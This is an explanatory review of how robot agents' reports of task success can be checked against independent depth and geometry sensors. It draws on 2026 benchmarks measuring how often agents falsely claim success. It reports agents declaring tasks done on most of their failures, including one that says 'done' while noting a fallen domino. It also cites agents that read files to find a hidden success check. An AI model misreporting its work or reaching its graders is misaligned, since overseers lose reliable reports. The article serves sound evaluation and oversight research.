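# Checking a robot agent's reports about the world with independent depth and geometry sensors

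## What is a world-state report, and what makes a check of it independent?

A world-state report is a statement by a robot's control software about the physical scene around the robot, or about how its task turned out. Suppose someone asks a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf. The arm picks up the cup, moves to the shelf and opens its gripper, and its software reports that the task is done. The cup may well be on the shelf, but the report would be the same if it were on the floor or still stuck in the gripper. Checking the report means comparing it with a measurement of the scene, and the comparison is of little use if the measurement comes from the same source as the report.

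The message comes from a robot agent, which is a learned model, plus the ordinary code around it, that chooses the robot's actions from sensor data and instructions. Some agents run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction directly to arm movements. Developers train VLAs on recordings of robots at work (970,000 of them for OpenVLA). Other agents run on a vision-language model (VLM), a general-purpose model that takes images and text and answers in text. A VLM cannot control the motors directly, so it writes a short program that moves the arm or closes the gripper, receives the results, and writes the next program.

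*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests program-writing agents on 25 simulated tasks. An agent ends its attempt by calling a function named "done", which records the agent's own judgement of whether it completed the task. A hidden program scores the physical outcome separately and never passes the score back to the agent. A vision-language-action model (VLA) on its own outputs only movements, so a system built on one needs another source for its reports. In *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026), that source is a vision-language model, which the system asks whether the step is complete when the robot releases an object.

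A false success claim is a report that a task is complete when it is not. An agent can fail without making one, by openly giving up or running out of time. *RoboARCade* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, excludes episodes that hit their budget from its count of wrong completion judgements because the agent makes no claim in them.

An agent also has a belief, meaning whatever its internal state encodes about the scene. A few systems store this belief in a form that people can inspect. The system in *Imagination-enabled Robot Perception* (Mania, Kenfack and colleagues, 2021) stores it as a virtual copy of the room, with a 3D model wherever the robot has detected an object. The system renders the image its cameras should capture if the copy is right and compares it with the image they do capture. If the virtual milk carton has a lid and the real one doesn't, the two images differ. In a VLM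 or a VLA, the belief is spread over many numerical activations, and nobody can simply read it off to see whether a false report reflects a false belief. Checking the report against the scene tests whether the report is true, whatever the agent believed.

"The task is done" is too vague to test. A checker can instead test a predicate, a yes-or-no relation between named things. Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, define a predicate as a name, an ordered list of arguments, and a classifier that returns true or false for a given state of the world. Logicians call a predicate applied to particular objects a ground atom. For example, Holding(spot, apple) is true when the robot Spot is holding the apple. The report about the cup asserts on(cup, shelf), and presumably also that the arm is no longer holding the cup, though "done" does not make that explicit.

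The wording of the predicate matters. *Make Your VLA More Robust* has its VLM verify that there is one soda can in the trash can, rather than that the robot placed it there, because a still picture can show a state but often can't show an action. The timing of the check also matters. *SimVerity* (2026), a study of smart-home agents, distinguishes the state a device reports, the effect an observer could see, and the effect once things have settled. It cites a simulated benchmark in which waiting three seconds before checking raised one agent's success rate at changing the lights from 44% to 62%. Checking a robot's work poses the same problem when, for example, a cup is still rocking as the gripper lets go.

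### Images, depth maps and point clouds

Each pixel in an ordinary camera image records the colour of the light arriving from one direction, but not how far that light travelled. In a depth map, each pixel records a distance from the sensor. Many robots carry cameras that produce both, a combination called RGB-D, for red, green, blue and depth.

A direction and a distance together fix a point in space. Calculating that point for every pixel turns the depth map into a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces visible to the sensor. The calculation needs two pieces of calibration data: the lens parameters (or "intrinsics"), which give each pixel's direction, and the sensor's pose, meaning its position and orientation. In *FEIJOA* (Agarwal, Curtis and colleagues, 2026), each record in the memory of a mobile robot that fetches and tidies objects contains a colour image, a depth map, the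 camera's intrinsics, and its pose in a shared coordinate frame. Without the pose, the robot could locate a cup-shaped surface 80 cm from the lens but could not determine whether it was above the shelf or next to it.

Calibration is never perfect. If the recorded pose of a camera is wrong by one degree of tilt, a point one metre away appears about 1.7 cm out of place. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran VLM-based agents on a real robot arm with two cameras and found that the cameras' position estimates for the same object sometimes differed by up to 1.5 cm. An error of that size matters much more for a cup near the edge of a shelf than for one in the middle of a deep shelf.

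Given a decent point cloud, a program can check on(cup, shelf) by measurement. It tests whether the lowest points of the cup are at the height of the board and inside the board's outline, and whether the points of the gripper are well clear. These tests depend on the cup's position and orientation. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simulator reports these exactly, while a physical robot can only estimate them.

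### Four judges of the same report

Wan and colleagues survey roughly 150 methods for verifying robot behaviour and sort them by the source of the judgement: a person, a rule written in advance, a learned model, or signals from inside the robot's own model. This is a reasonable way to compare costs, but it is less helpful for judging independence, which depends on how much the check has in common with the agent. A rule written in advance, for example, may run on the agent's own camera feed, so a smear on the lens could cause errors in both the agent's report and the check.

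The simplest check is for the agent to look again at its own images. This check uses the same camera and model as the original report, and the same running record of the plan the agent has just carried out. Often the agent doesn't look again at all. In one of Bai and colleagues' real-robot episodes, the agent Claude Code wrote a program that set down three dominoes without checking their spacing, then wrongly declared the task complete. In their simulated tasks, more than a fifth of completion claims were false. Claude Code made about 70% of its analysed false claims without taking another observation, and the other agent, Codex, about 92%.

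Another model can check a report by reading the same images. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh judge only the final frames the agent had already received, and it recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model with an empty context, so much of the problem was in how the agent used its evidence, not in the camera. Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) build this separation into their system in *Know Your Body*, where the verifying call receives fixed criteria, observations and the arm's measured motion, but not the planner's account of its own success. They concede that the planner and verifier may be the same VLM, and they require measurements before the system revises anything it will reuse in later tasks.

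A new model that checks the same images isn't committed to the agent's plan, but it has no more visual information than the agent had. If the gripper blocks the view of the cup in every frame, the new model can't see the cup either. It may also share the agent's tendencies. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) warns that VLM judges in general are biased toward reporting success.

A separate sensor can supply evidence that the agent never had. For example, a depth camera could be bolted to the wall opposite the shelf, with its readings sent only to the checker. If the agent misreads an image, that mistake can't affect the distances the wall camera measures. The two cameras still share the room, the lighting and perhaps a calibration procedure, so the wall camera's errors may be related to the agent's.

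Depth data alone doesn't provide this separation. The agents in *RUIBench* receive depth data themselves and still make false claims. In *Closing the Loop in Humanoid VLA*, Ren, Ge and colleagues (2026) deliberately share the data. Their humanoid robot keeps a 3D record of each object relevant to the task, computed from depth pixels, and both the model that moves the robot and the program that checks the result use these records. They argue that when the two use different records, small errors make the robot move on too early or recover in the wrong way. Sharing records seems right for completing tasks, but it is a weakness when testing a report, because an error in the records affects both the action and the check. An image model decides which pixels belong to the cup. If it picks out a nearby bowl instead, the arm will put the bowl on the shelf and the check will confirm that the "cup"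 is there, even though all the distances are accurate.

That leaves a person or a simulator as the source of truth. Human operators judged the outcome of the 650 real-robot episodes in *RUIBench*. Human judgment is about the best check available, but it takes far too much labour for a robot that works all day. In simulation, a short program reads the exact state of the scene, and most researchers treat its result as the truth.

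*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the success checks of 142 tasks in three simulated benchmarks and confirmed 61 defects across 49 tasks. Of these defects, 40 caused a check to count work the robot had not done. In one task, the robot has to place an object on a stand. The check tested whether the object was within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and whether the gripper commands were set to "open". In the audit, the arm held a computer mouse above the stand and the program sent the open command. The check returned success on the next simulation step, while the mouse was still in the gripper, 21 cm up in the air. The simulator had the true height of the mouse and the true position of the fingers, but the check used neither, and relied on the robot's own command as evidence that it had released the mouse.

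A checker's independence therefore depends on which of its inputs passed through the agent, and on whether the agent can access the checker. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* advises keeping the checker out of the agent's reach, and cites a case in which agents read files that no physical robot could have read and found a hidden success check within a single session.

### Confirmed, contradicted or undetermined

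The sensors and program that test a report make up the checker. A good checker can confirm the report, contradict it, or return "undetermined" when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. This can happen because the arm is in the way, the sensor got no reading from a shiny surface, or the cup's measured height falls inside the margin of error.

Systems that allow only two answers have to count these cases as one or the other. Athalye and colleagues let their VLM answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and then count "unknown" as false. *PROVE* (2026), an automatic evaluator for mobile robots, returns only success or failure, and passes a task only if the final images positively confirm every condition. To avoid failing a task because the gripper hides a properly placed object in one view, it examines three camera views at six moments, 18 images in all. Counting unclear cases as failures is defensible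 when the worst outcome is passing a task that failed. But a failure result from *PROVE* can mean either that the object is in the wrong place or that no camera had a clear view of it, and a robot should react quite differently to the two.

*WorldSketch* (2026) describes how a forced answer lowered a robot system's confidence in a nearly correct model of a toaster oven's door hinge. One push opened the door all the way to its stop. The verifier, which checks for changes in depth or colour, detected none and reported that the push had failed, and the system's confidence in its hinge model fell from 0.74 to 0.22. When the robot repeated the push, the verifier returned "uncertain", so the system sent the before-and-after pictures to a VLM, which classified the door as fully open. Confidence rose to 0.88. The verifier had first treated "no change detected" as "nothing happened". Lou and colleagues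 have a rule against this error, which requires the result to be recorded as unknown, never as "no effect", when something blocks the view.

An undetermined answer is useful mainly because of what can follow it. Ren and colleagues' robot looks again or locates the object again. *Gamma* (2026), a memory system for robots, defers the claim and keeps it from affecting the plan until supporting evidence turns up. Agarwal and colleagues return "uncertain" to the agent along with the images and let it choose the next step. But a checker that always returns "undetermined" never makes a mistake, so anyone quoting a checker's error rate should also give the share of reports on which it reached a verdict.

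### What geometry can and cannot test

Distance measurements can test where an object is, whether it touches or rests on something else (to within the sensor's error), and whether it is inside a container. Ren and colleagues check relations of this type, including support, containment, and the distance between a hand and its target. Distance measurements cannot show whether a cup is clean, whose it is, or whether it holds tea or coffee filled to the same level, because these differences do not change the shape being measured.

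The tasks in these papers contain many conditions like that. One of Agarwal and colleagues' instructions tells the robot to wipe a sad face off a whiteboard. A marker line has practically no thickness, so a point cloud of the board is the same before and after wiping, and the system has to judge from colour images whether the face is gone. For a similar reason, Athalye and colleagues compute some predicates from measured properties such as position and size, and have a VLM evaluate others from pictures. Ren and colleagues let their robot consult a VLM when it is unclear what category an object belongs to, or whether a person has accepted an object the robot is handing over.

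Most reports mix the two kinds of condition. "The cup of tea is on the shelf" combines on(cup, shelf) with contains(cup, tea). A checker that has only geometry can confirm that the cup is on the shelf, but it must return "undetermined" for the tea, so it can't confirm the whole report. It can still contradict the report if the cup is on the floor, because one false part makes the whole report wrong, whatever the cup contains.

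## How often do robot agents report success that did not happen?

In two simulated benchmarks from 2026, between 5% and 27% of the success claims from the strongest robot agents were false. A second set of figures from the same episodes, from 15% to 82%, measures something different but is easy to mistake for the first.

Suppose a robot attempts 100 tasks and completes 70. It claims success on all 70 and on 24 of the 30 it failed. Of its 94 claims of success, 24 are false, or 26%. It also claimed success on 24 of its 30 failures, or 80%. The 26% rate is useful for deciding whether to believe a report of "done", and the 80% rate for estimating how many failures the robot will report as successes.

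Both benchmarks measure these rates by comparing the agent's claims with the verdict of a scoring program, which the agent never sees.

### Agents with depth cameras

Bai and colleagues built *RUIBench* from 30 varied tasks, including solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, copying a block house from a drawing, finding the lightest of three coins with a balance, playing Simon Says, and pushing a graphics card into its slot. They ran the full test on two coding agents that they had connected to the robot: Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

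The agents worked with colour and depth images, and an image model outlined the objects for them. On 100 labelled frames, this pipeline found 93% of the objects and located them with errors of 0.5 to 0.7 cm. The simulation advanced 8 seconds for every reply from the model, and the rest of the scene kept moving meanwhile. An episode ended when the agent declared the task complete, gave up, or ran out of turns or time. Reaching the goal did not end it, so the agent had to decide when to stop.

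Each agent attempted every task through 13 control interfaces, ranging from individual joint angles to ready-made skills such as picking and placing. Bai and colleagues calculated the claim rates from one layout per task, or 390 episodes per agent. The counts given here are the only whole numbers that fit their published percentages. Claude Code failed 117 episodes and claimed success in 96 of them. Codex failed 110 and claimed success in 78.

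The same arithmetic shows that both agents claimed every success they achieved, so an episode that ended without a claim of success had always failed. A claim of success was much less informative. Claude Code failed 30.0% of its episodes, and 26.0% of its claims were false, so assuming that every task had succeeded would have been wrong only slightly more often than trusting its claims. Codex did a little better. It failed 28.2% of its episodes, and 21.8% of its claims were false.

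Some of these claims may be false because the robot broke a rule, which Bai and colleagues count as a failure. Every move in the Tower of Hanoi must be legal, and in a treasure hunt the robot may lift only one of four shells. If the robot makes an illegal move but still finishes with all the rings on the right peg, its claim of success is false, yet a depth camera pointed at the finished stack would measure the correct arrangement. Such cases are probably a minority, since the fresh judge recognised most false claims from the final images, but catching them takes a sensor that records the whole task.

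### Agents without depth cameras

Lyu and colleagues gave the agents in *CodeActionBench* colour cameras and contact feedback, but no depth sensor. An agent could judge distance by moving the wrist camera and comparing the two views, or by advancing the gripper until it touched a surface. The benchmark covers nine combinations of a model and a harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its calls. Each combination attempted each of 25 tasks three times with a simulated two-armed robot. Of the 675 attempts, 184 succeeded. The "done" call that ends an attempt includes a true-or-false field for success.

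The three most successful combinations of model and harness were GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI (the command-line version of Codex), Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, and Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own "reference" harness. The table shows both error rates alongside the share of episodes that failed.

| Benchmark and agent | Episodes that failed | Success claims that were false | Failures claimed as successes |
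|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues: Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 117 of 390 (30.0%) | 96 of 369 (26.0%) | 96 of 117 (82.1%) |
| Bai and colleagues: GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 110 of 390 (28.2%) | 78 of 358 (21.8%) | 78 of 110 (70.9%) |
| Lyu and colleagues: GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 20 of 75 (26.7%) | 3 of 57 (5.3%) | 3 of 20 (15.0%) |
| Lyu and colleagues: Opus 5, reference harness | 38 of 75 (50.7%) | 13 of 49 (26.5%) | 13 of 38 (34.2%) |
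| Lyu and colleagues: Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 of 75 (54.7%) | 11 of 41 (26.8%) | 11 of 41 (26.8%) |

(In the bottom row, it is a coincidence that Opus 5 made 41 success claims and also failed 41 attempts.)

The three Opus agents differ in how well they report their work, even though the table shows that 26% or 27% of each agent's success claims were false. Opus 5.5 failed less often than Opus 5 but reported most of its failures as successes. Opus 5 failed more than half the time, and in most of those failures it either reported the failure or never got to make a claim.

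The six weaker combinations in *CodeActionBench* mostly ran out of budget before claiming anything, but the claims they did make could be unreliable. Gemini 3.6 Flash made 19 false success claims and succeeded in 15 attempts, so more than half of its success claims must have been false.

Across all nine combinations, the agents claimed success 247 times, and 74 of those claims (30%) were false. Their reports of failure were far more reliable, with 72 right and 2 wrong. If only some reports can be checked, it makes sense to use nearly all the checks on success claims.

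### How the success rate changes the figures

The share of claims that are false depends on how often the robot succeeds, as well as on how well the agent judges its own work. Let s be the share of episodes that succeed, c the share of failures that the agent claims as successes, and u the share of successes that it claims. The share of claims that are false is then

$$f = \frac{(1-s)\,c}{(1-s)\,c + s\,u}$$

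For Claude Code in *RUIBench*, s is 0.70, c is 0.82 and u is 1, so 26% of its success claims are false. If the robot's hardware and skills improved until it succeeded 90% of the time, and the agent still claimed 82% of its failures as successes, 8% of its success claims would be false. The agent would have fewer failures to misreport but would be no better at noticing them.

The formula also predicts that a larger share of success claims will be false when an agent succeeds less often, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to use these agents outside a simulator. On a real arm, Bai and colleagues found that Claude Code succeeded in only 39.4% of episodes. If it reported success on the same share of its failures as in simulation, about 56% of its success claims would be false. For Codex, which succeeded in 56.9% of real episodes, the figure would be about 35%. These are projections,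 because the published claim rates cover only the simulated episodes. The real arm also attempted only five tasks, compared with thirty in simulation, and an agent might notice its failures more or less often with real cameras and objects.

The two error rates can move in opposite directions. Bai and colleagues ran Claude Code on three of their interfaces in two ways, for 90 episodes each way. When it issued one action at a time, it failed 38 episodes and claimed success in 27 of them (71%). When it wrote short programs that combined several actions, it failed 22 episodes and claimed success in 19 of them (86%). Assuming it claimed success whenever it succeeded, as it did across the full set of interfaces, the share of its success claims that were false fell from 34% to 22%.

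When the model wrote programs, its claims of success were more likely to be true, but a larger share of the remaining failures came with a claim of success. This is possibly because the model had fewer opportunities to notice a mistake, since the typical episode took 14 replies with programs and 29 without. Chance could also account for part of the difference, as there were only 22 failures with programs.

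### One model, two very different results

GPT-6 Astra in Codex failed about equally often in both benchmarks, but it claimed success in 71% of its failures in one and 15% in the other. The benchmarks differ in too many ways for this gap to show that one of them is wrong or that depth cameras make an agent overconfident.

The benchmarks differ most in how episodes end. More than 90% of the episodes in *RUIBench* ended with a completion claim. In *CodeActionBench*, 345 of the 491 failed attempts ended without one, nearly always because the agent had reached a limit on its tool calls or the robot's movement time. Lyu and colleagues set the movement limit at five times the length of a demonstration, with a minimum of 60 simulated seconds. An agent that reaches a limit is stopped before it can make a false claim, but its failure still counts in the denominator.

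Opus 5's rate of false success claims depends heavily on its silent failures, the failed attempts in which it gave no verdict. When it did give a verdict on a failed attempt, it claimed success about half the time (13 of 27 in the reference harness and 11 of 23 in Claude Code). In Claude Code, it claimed success in 27% of all failed attempts. If it had also claimed success in every silent failure, that share would have been 71%.

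But the limits cannot explain Astra's result, because only three of its 20 failures ended without a claim. Even if all three had become false claims, its share would have been 30%, far below the 71% in *RUIBench*. The small sample is not enough to explain the result either. With 3 false claims in 20 failures, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 36%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the three attempts at each task start from an identical scene.

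The wording of the final question may account for some of the gap. In *CodeActionBench*, an agent can end an attempt and mark it as unsuccessful in the same call, while in *RUIBench* it has to choose between a "done" command and a command for giving up. Bai and colleagues describe an episode in which Codex had to stand dominoes in a row leading to a bell. Codex called the "done" command but mentioned in its closing message that one blue domino had fallen over. This reasonably counts as a false success claim, since any software that acts on the command would treat the job as finished. But if the command had included a true-or-false field for success, Codex might have marked it false. Nobody has tested this by changing only the question.

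The tasks also differ. *RUIBench* includes puzzles with rules and scenes that change while the model generates a reply, whereas *CodeActionBench* stops its clock during that time. A missed call in Simon Says can leave no trace in the final scene, which makes it much harder to notice than a bottle lying on the table when it should be in a bin.

The agents also had different information about distance. Astra used two-view triangulation in all 75 of its *CodeActionBench* attempts. It had to gather its own evidence about where things were, which perhaps made it more likely to notice that something was out of place, though this is speculation. To find out whether a depth sensor makes false claims more or less common, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the sensor, and neither benchmark does that.

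The scoring programs are another source of error. The instructions in *CodeActionBench* give the goal but not the scorer's exact tolerances. In one task, a can must end up within 4 cm horizontally of either of two marked points in a box. An agent that leaves it 5 cm from the nearer one and reports success has made a false claim by the benchmark's definition, though many people would accept the result.

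A scorer can also be too generous, as many were in the audit by Song and colleagues, and then it counts false claims as true. Lyu and colleagues started from an existing set of checks and rewrote several, apparently to prevent this. The original check for putting bread in a skillet could have passed while the robot was still holding the bread above the pan, so they added a test that both grippers had let go. They also wrote a reference solution for each of the 25 tasks and confirmed that it succeeded within the limits, so none of the failures came from an impossible task.

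### False claims when the agent does not need to see

False claims may not come mainly from poor vision. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a simulated household robot that processed no images. A "look around" tool gave the model a text list of nearby objects and their locations, taken directly from the simulator. Grasping was also easy, because an object attached to the arm once the arm came close enough.

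The robot's first task was to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard with three shelves. Its second was to swap the mug and the cube, which meant finding a temporary place for one of them. At the end, the model filed a report marked success or failure, and the researchers compared that status with the simulator's state.

Three of the four models completed the first task in every trial, and the fourth, Qwen3 Coder, completed it in 80% of trials. Every model except Claude 4 Sonnet, which again succeeded every time, did worse on the swap. DeepSeek V3.1 completed it in 75.5% of trials, Qwen3 Coder in 66.2% and GPT-4.1 in 44.4%.

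Shaji and colleagues present the reports in confusion matrices, two-by-two tables that count how often each reported outcome coincided with each actual one. Every model that failed reported some of its failures as successes. DeepSeek reported success in every trial. Its success rates imply that it failed about 75 of its 306 swaps and none of its 311 attempts at the first task. It therefore reported 100% of its failures as successes, but only about 12% of its success reports were false. Judged by the 12% alone, DeepSeek would look better than most of the agents in the table above, even though its reports did not distinguish success from failure. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the share of failures reported as successes cannot be calculated, because it had no failures in 34 trials.

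The models date from 2025, and DeepSeek and Qwen3 Coder ran in compressed versions, which can reduce quality, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. It is more useful to know that the model made false claims even though it could have asked for the mug's location and received a correct answer, so a better camera would not have helped. In some trials, the model refused to start a task, saying it had already finished it.

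False reports can also affect later tasks. The robot in this study saves each report to a memory, which it searches when a similar task comes up. Each entry includes the model's own verdict, so a failed swap that the model reported as a success is stored as an example of how to do the swap. Qwen3 Coder's success rate on the swap fell slightly as memories accumulated, and Shaji and colleagues suspect that wrongly labelled entries were responsible. The evidence is weak, because they tested at most three stored executions and found no consistent effect across the models, but the mechanism is plausible. They propose having a person or a separate model check each claim before the robot stores it.

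### Issuing a command and achieving the result

False claims often come from treating a command as evidence of its result. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that can approach a seat and issue a "sit" command without ending up seated. A report based on the command would then be false. A check can also wrongly rely on the command, as with the computer mouse that was still in the gripper.

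The Embodied Agent Arena benchmark tests ten VLM-based agents on 1,000 cases, including 182 robot-manipulation tasks. An evaluator inspects the final state and ignores anything the agent declares. A planning task with several conditions succeeds only if all of them hold at the end. For example, if the task is to heat an object and put it somewhere, a hot object in the wrong place counts as a failure.

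Huang and colleagues describe several ways an agent can carry out its actions properly and still fail to meet a condition of the task. The gripper can move precisely to its target and close without holding the object. The agent can place an item on the outer part of a fixture when it belongs in the basin. It can also stop before the required state is reached. Asking the agent to review its own answers doesn't reliably fix such errors, because the review sometimes replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Opus 5.5, the best agent in the manipulation tasks, succeeded in 47.8% of them, which leaves many failures that an agent could misreport.

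The failures in *CodeActionBench* follow a similar pattern. Lyu and colleagues looked for the earliest stage at which each failed attempt went wrong. In 57 of the 99 failures of the three best combinations, the robot either didn't get or keep control of the object, or reached the right area but didn't achieve or maintain the required state. Most of the weaker agents' failures came before the arm reached the relevant place.

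As agents improve, more of their failures may look nearly like successes. A bottle can slip from the gripper on the way to the bin, or a block can end up a few centimetres from the centre of the stack. The agent has issued all the right commands, and its record of the attempt may look much like the record of a success. But the object is in a different position, which a depth sensor can measure.

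## Does a false report mean a false belief?

An agent can make a false report without having a false belief. Suppose an arm has dropped a cup on the floor, and its agent reports that the cup is on the shelf. The agent may have lacked evidence, perhaps because the gripper blocked the camera's view of the shelf. It may have misread the evidence and mistaken a jar on the shelf for the cup. Or the images may have clearly shown an empty shelf, and the agent ended the task with "success" anyway.

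A new sensor can supply missing evidence if it has a view of the right place. It can also prevent some misreadings, because a measured height of zero is harder to misinterpret than a cluttered picture, but the agent can still attach a correct distance to the wrong object. A new sensor won't help if the agent's report doesn't depend on what the agent could tell from its sensors. A separate checker can detect the false report in all three cases, because it only compares the report with the cup's position. Knowing which of the three caused the false report is mainly useful for repairing the agent.

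### What the agents had already been shown

Bai and colleagues used a fresh judge, GPT-6 Astra, which helps to show whether the evidence was missing. They gave it the instruction, the task's hint, and the last image from each camera before the agent declared the task complete. They asked it to decide from these whether the task had succeeded, and to give a reason.

The judge recognised most of the false claims. It also confirmed 95.4% of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7% of Codex's, so it was not catching false claims simply by rejecting every claim.

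The published percentages are consistent with 47 false claims from each agent, of which the judge recognised 33 from Claude Code and 38 from Codex. Claude Code made 23 of its 33 claims, and Codex 35 of its 38, without requesting another observation before declaring success. They still had recent images, because the software returns new ones from every camera after each reply that moves an arm.

The analysis covers only 23 of the 30 tasks in RUIBench. In six of the others, such as playing a tune or identifying an acid, the final images are a poor guide to the outcome, and the judge rejected many true completions. Bai and colleagues excluded these tasks so that the judge's mistakes would not count as visible failures. They also excluded folding a T-shirt, which neither agent managed in the analysed episodes.

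The exclusions are sensible, but they favour tasks whose results show in a picture. If the count of 47 is right, 49 of Claude Code's 96 false claims and 31 of Codex's 78 came from the seven excluded tasks. The judge therefore recognised about a third of all Claude Code's false claims and half of Codex's, and nobody knows how many of the rest were visible.

In Codex's 38 cases, the judge was the same model that had made the claim, and it could read the evidence when that was its only task. Claude Code runs on a different model, Opus 5.5, so its 33 cases show only that the evidence was there, and Opus might have misread it. Where the judge missed the failure, it may have misread the images, or the images may not have shown the failure, as with an illegal move in the Tower of Hanoi.

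The fresh context also removed the agent's plan and its long history of actions, and replaced an open-ended job with a direct question about the result. Because all of these changed at once, the experiment can't show whether the agent never examined its last images or examined them and carried on regardless.

An agent's closing message sometimes helps show whether it believed its false report. Codex claimed success while admitting that a domino had fallen, so its claim did not follow from what it had noticed. In a chess task, it had to put a white knight on the black king's square. Codex admitted that the knight was lying on its side but reported that it was on the correct square, while the judge located it near the edge of the board. A depth camera could have corrected the reported position, but Codex had noticed without one that the knight had fallen over.

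### Reaching the goal and reporting it

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separates what an agent achieves from what it reports. Its benchmark, VIGIL, has 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. The agent receives one first-person colour image per step and no signal that an action has worked. To end an episode itself, it must file a report with a status such as "success", "fail", "open" or "closed".

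Each episode gets two scores. The first, W, is 1 if the goal holds in the simulator at the end. The second, B, is 1 only if the goal holds and the agent also filed a report that matches the simulator's state. Averaged over many episodes, W minus B is the share in which the agent reached the goal but didn't correctly report it.

Two models with nearly the same W can have very different values of B. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% of episodes and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%, but B was 37.1% for Doubao and 17.4% for InternVL. InternVL reached the goal 399 times, and in 201 of those episodes it used up its remaining steps without filing a report, mostly by moving around the house. A benchmark that counted only correctly reported successes would make InternVL look much worse at the physical task than it was.

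False claims of success were also common. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, 65% to 88% of these claims came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to its target nor changed any relevant object.

A model that falsely reports success may have misjudged the scene, or it may report "success" by default to end an episode, whatever the images show. Chen and colleagues say that VIGIL cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it records only what the agent does and reports, which would be the same in both cases. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, filed 923 reports, of which 211 were correct under B and 699 were false. That leaves only about 13 correct admissions of failure. This record is consistent both with an agent that reports "success" by default and with one that almost always judges that it has finished.

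Some of VIGIL's tasks narrow down the cause. In one group, the agent starts with an object in view and only has to report whether it is open or closed, or on or off. RoboBrain2.5-4B scored zero on all 125 of these episodes, although the object was observable at the end of 94.4% of them. The model answered only "success" or "fail", which the scorer could not accept, so a better camera would not have raised its score.

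In another of these episodes, several models received the same image of a closed microwave. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 correctly reported "closed", while Doubao reported "open". Doubao probably misread the image, and depth data might have prevented the error, because an open microwave door sticks out well beyond the front panel. Claude Sonnet 4 turned away from the microwave before it reported "closed". The answer was correct, but the benchmark counted the report as false because the microwave was no longer in view.

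Chen and colleagues also tested whether more information about the agent's actions would improve its reports. After each action, they told the agent whether the object was too far away to reach and whether something had blocked its path. A physical robot could get similar signals from its own joints and motor controllers. The effect varied by model:

| Model | Change in false reports | Change in B |
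|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −9.2 points | +13.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | −3.6 points | +2.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −23.0 points | +0.9 points |

Claude Sonnet 4 made far fewer false reports, but it rarely replaced them with correct reports of success, and it ran out of steps more often. GPT-5.4 still made a false report in about half of its episodes. The signals never indicated whether the agent had reached the goal, so these results are only weak evidence of how a depth camera pointed at the shelf would affect its reports. They show that additional data can reduce false claims without making the agent much better at completing and reporting its tasks.

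### Looking for a belief inside the model

Researchers can look beyond a model's behaviour by examining its activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. A linear probe is a simple formula trained to predict a fact about the scene from these numbers. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied linear probes to OpenVLA, which outputs movements and makes no reports.

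The researchers ran OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks in which a robot puts a black bowl on a plate, and kept five successful episodes of each task. At every time step, they recorded the activations from 33 layers (counting the input layer), with 4,096 numbers per layer. A program with access to the simulator also labelled 236 statements, called ground atoms, as true or false at each step. Of these, 224 described objects, such as on(bowl, plate). The other 12 described the action, such as whether the robot had grasped the bowl or should be moving towards the plate.

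Lu and colleagues then discarded any atom that was true in less than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames, because a probe could get it right without using the activations. For each layer, they trained one probe on the object atoms and another on the action atoms, 66 probes in all. Each probe calculates

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(Wh + b)$$

where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers learned during training, and σ converts each result to a value between 0 and 1. A value near 1 for on(bowl, plate) means that the probe predicts the bowl is on the plate. Training changes only the probe and leaves OpenVLA as it was. For the test, Lu and colleagues used whole episodes that they had kept out of the training data.

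The probes were more than 90% accurate in most layers and much less accurate in the input layer. Lu and colleagues had expected facts about objects to appear in earlier layers and facts about actions in later ones, but found no such pattern. They suspect the test was too easy. Apart from the two black bowls, every object started in the same place in all ten tasks, and the destination was always the plate. High accuracy can also be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If an atom is false in 90% of frames, a probe that always answers "false" is 90% accurate.

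A more serious problem for studying false reports is that every episode ended successfully, with the bowl on the plate. A probe could therefore have scored well by detecting only that the gripper had opened above the plate. Such a probe would give the same answer if the bowl had slipped out on the way.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*. A robot model's activations influence its actions. Those actions change the scene, and so change the next activations. A probe that predicts on(bowl, plate) may therefore be detecting the model's plan to put the bowl on the plate rather than its estimate of where the bowl is.

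Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, tested a probe on failures, using the VLA π0.5. They trained it on successful episodes to predict the fraction of the episode remaining. If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, a robot should have 25% of the task left after 15 seconds. If the probe's estimate at that point is 60%, the robot appears far behind schedule, and a monitor raises an alarm.

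They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5. On 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, the probe scored 0.909 when judging whole runs and 0.788 when judging individual moments. With the alarm set to go off in 5% of successful runs, the probe detected 64% of the failures by the end of the run.

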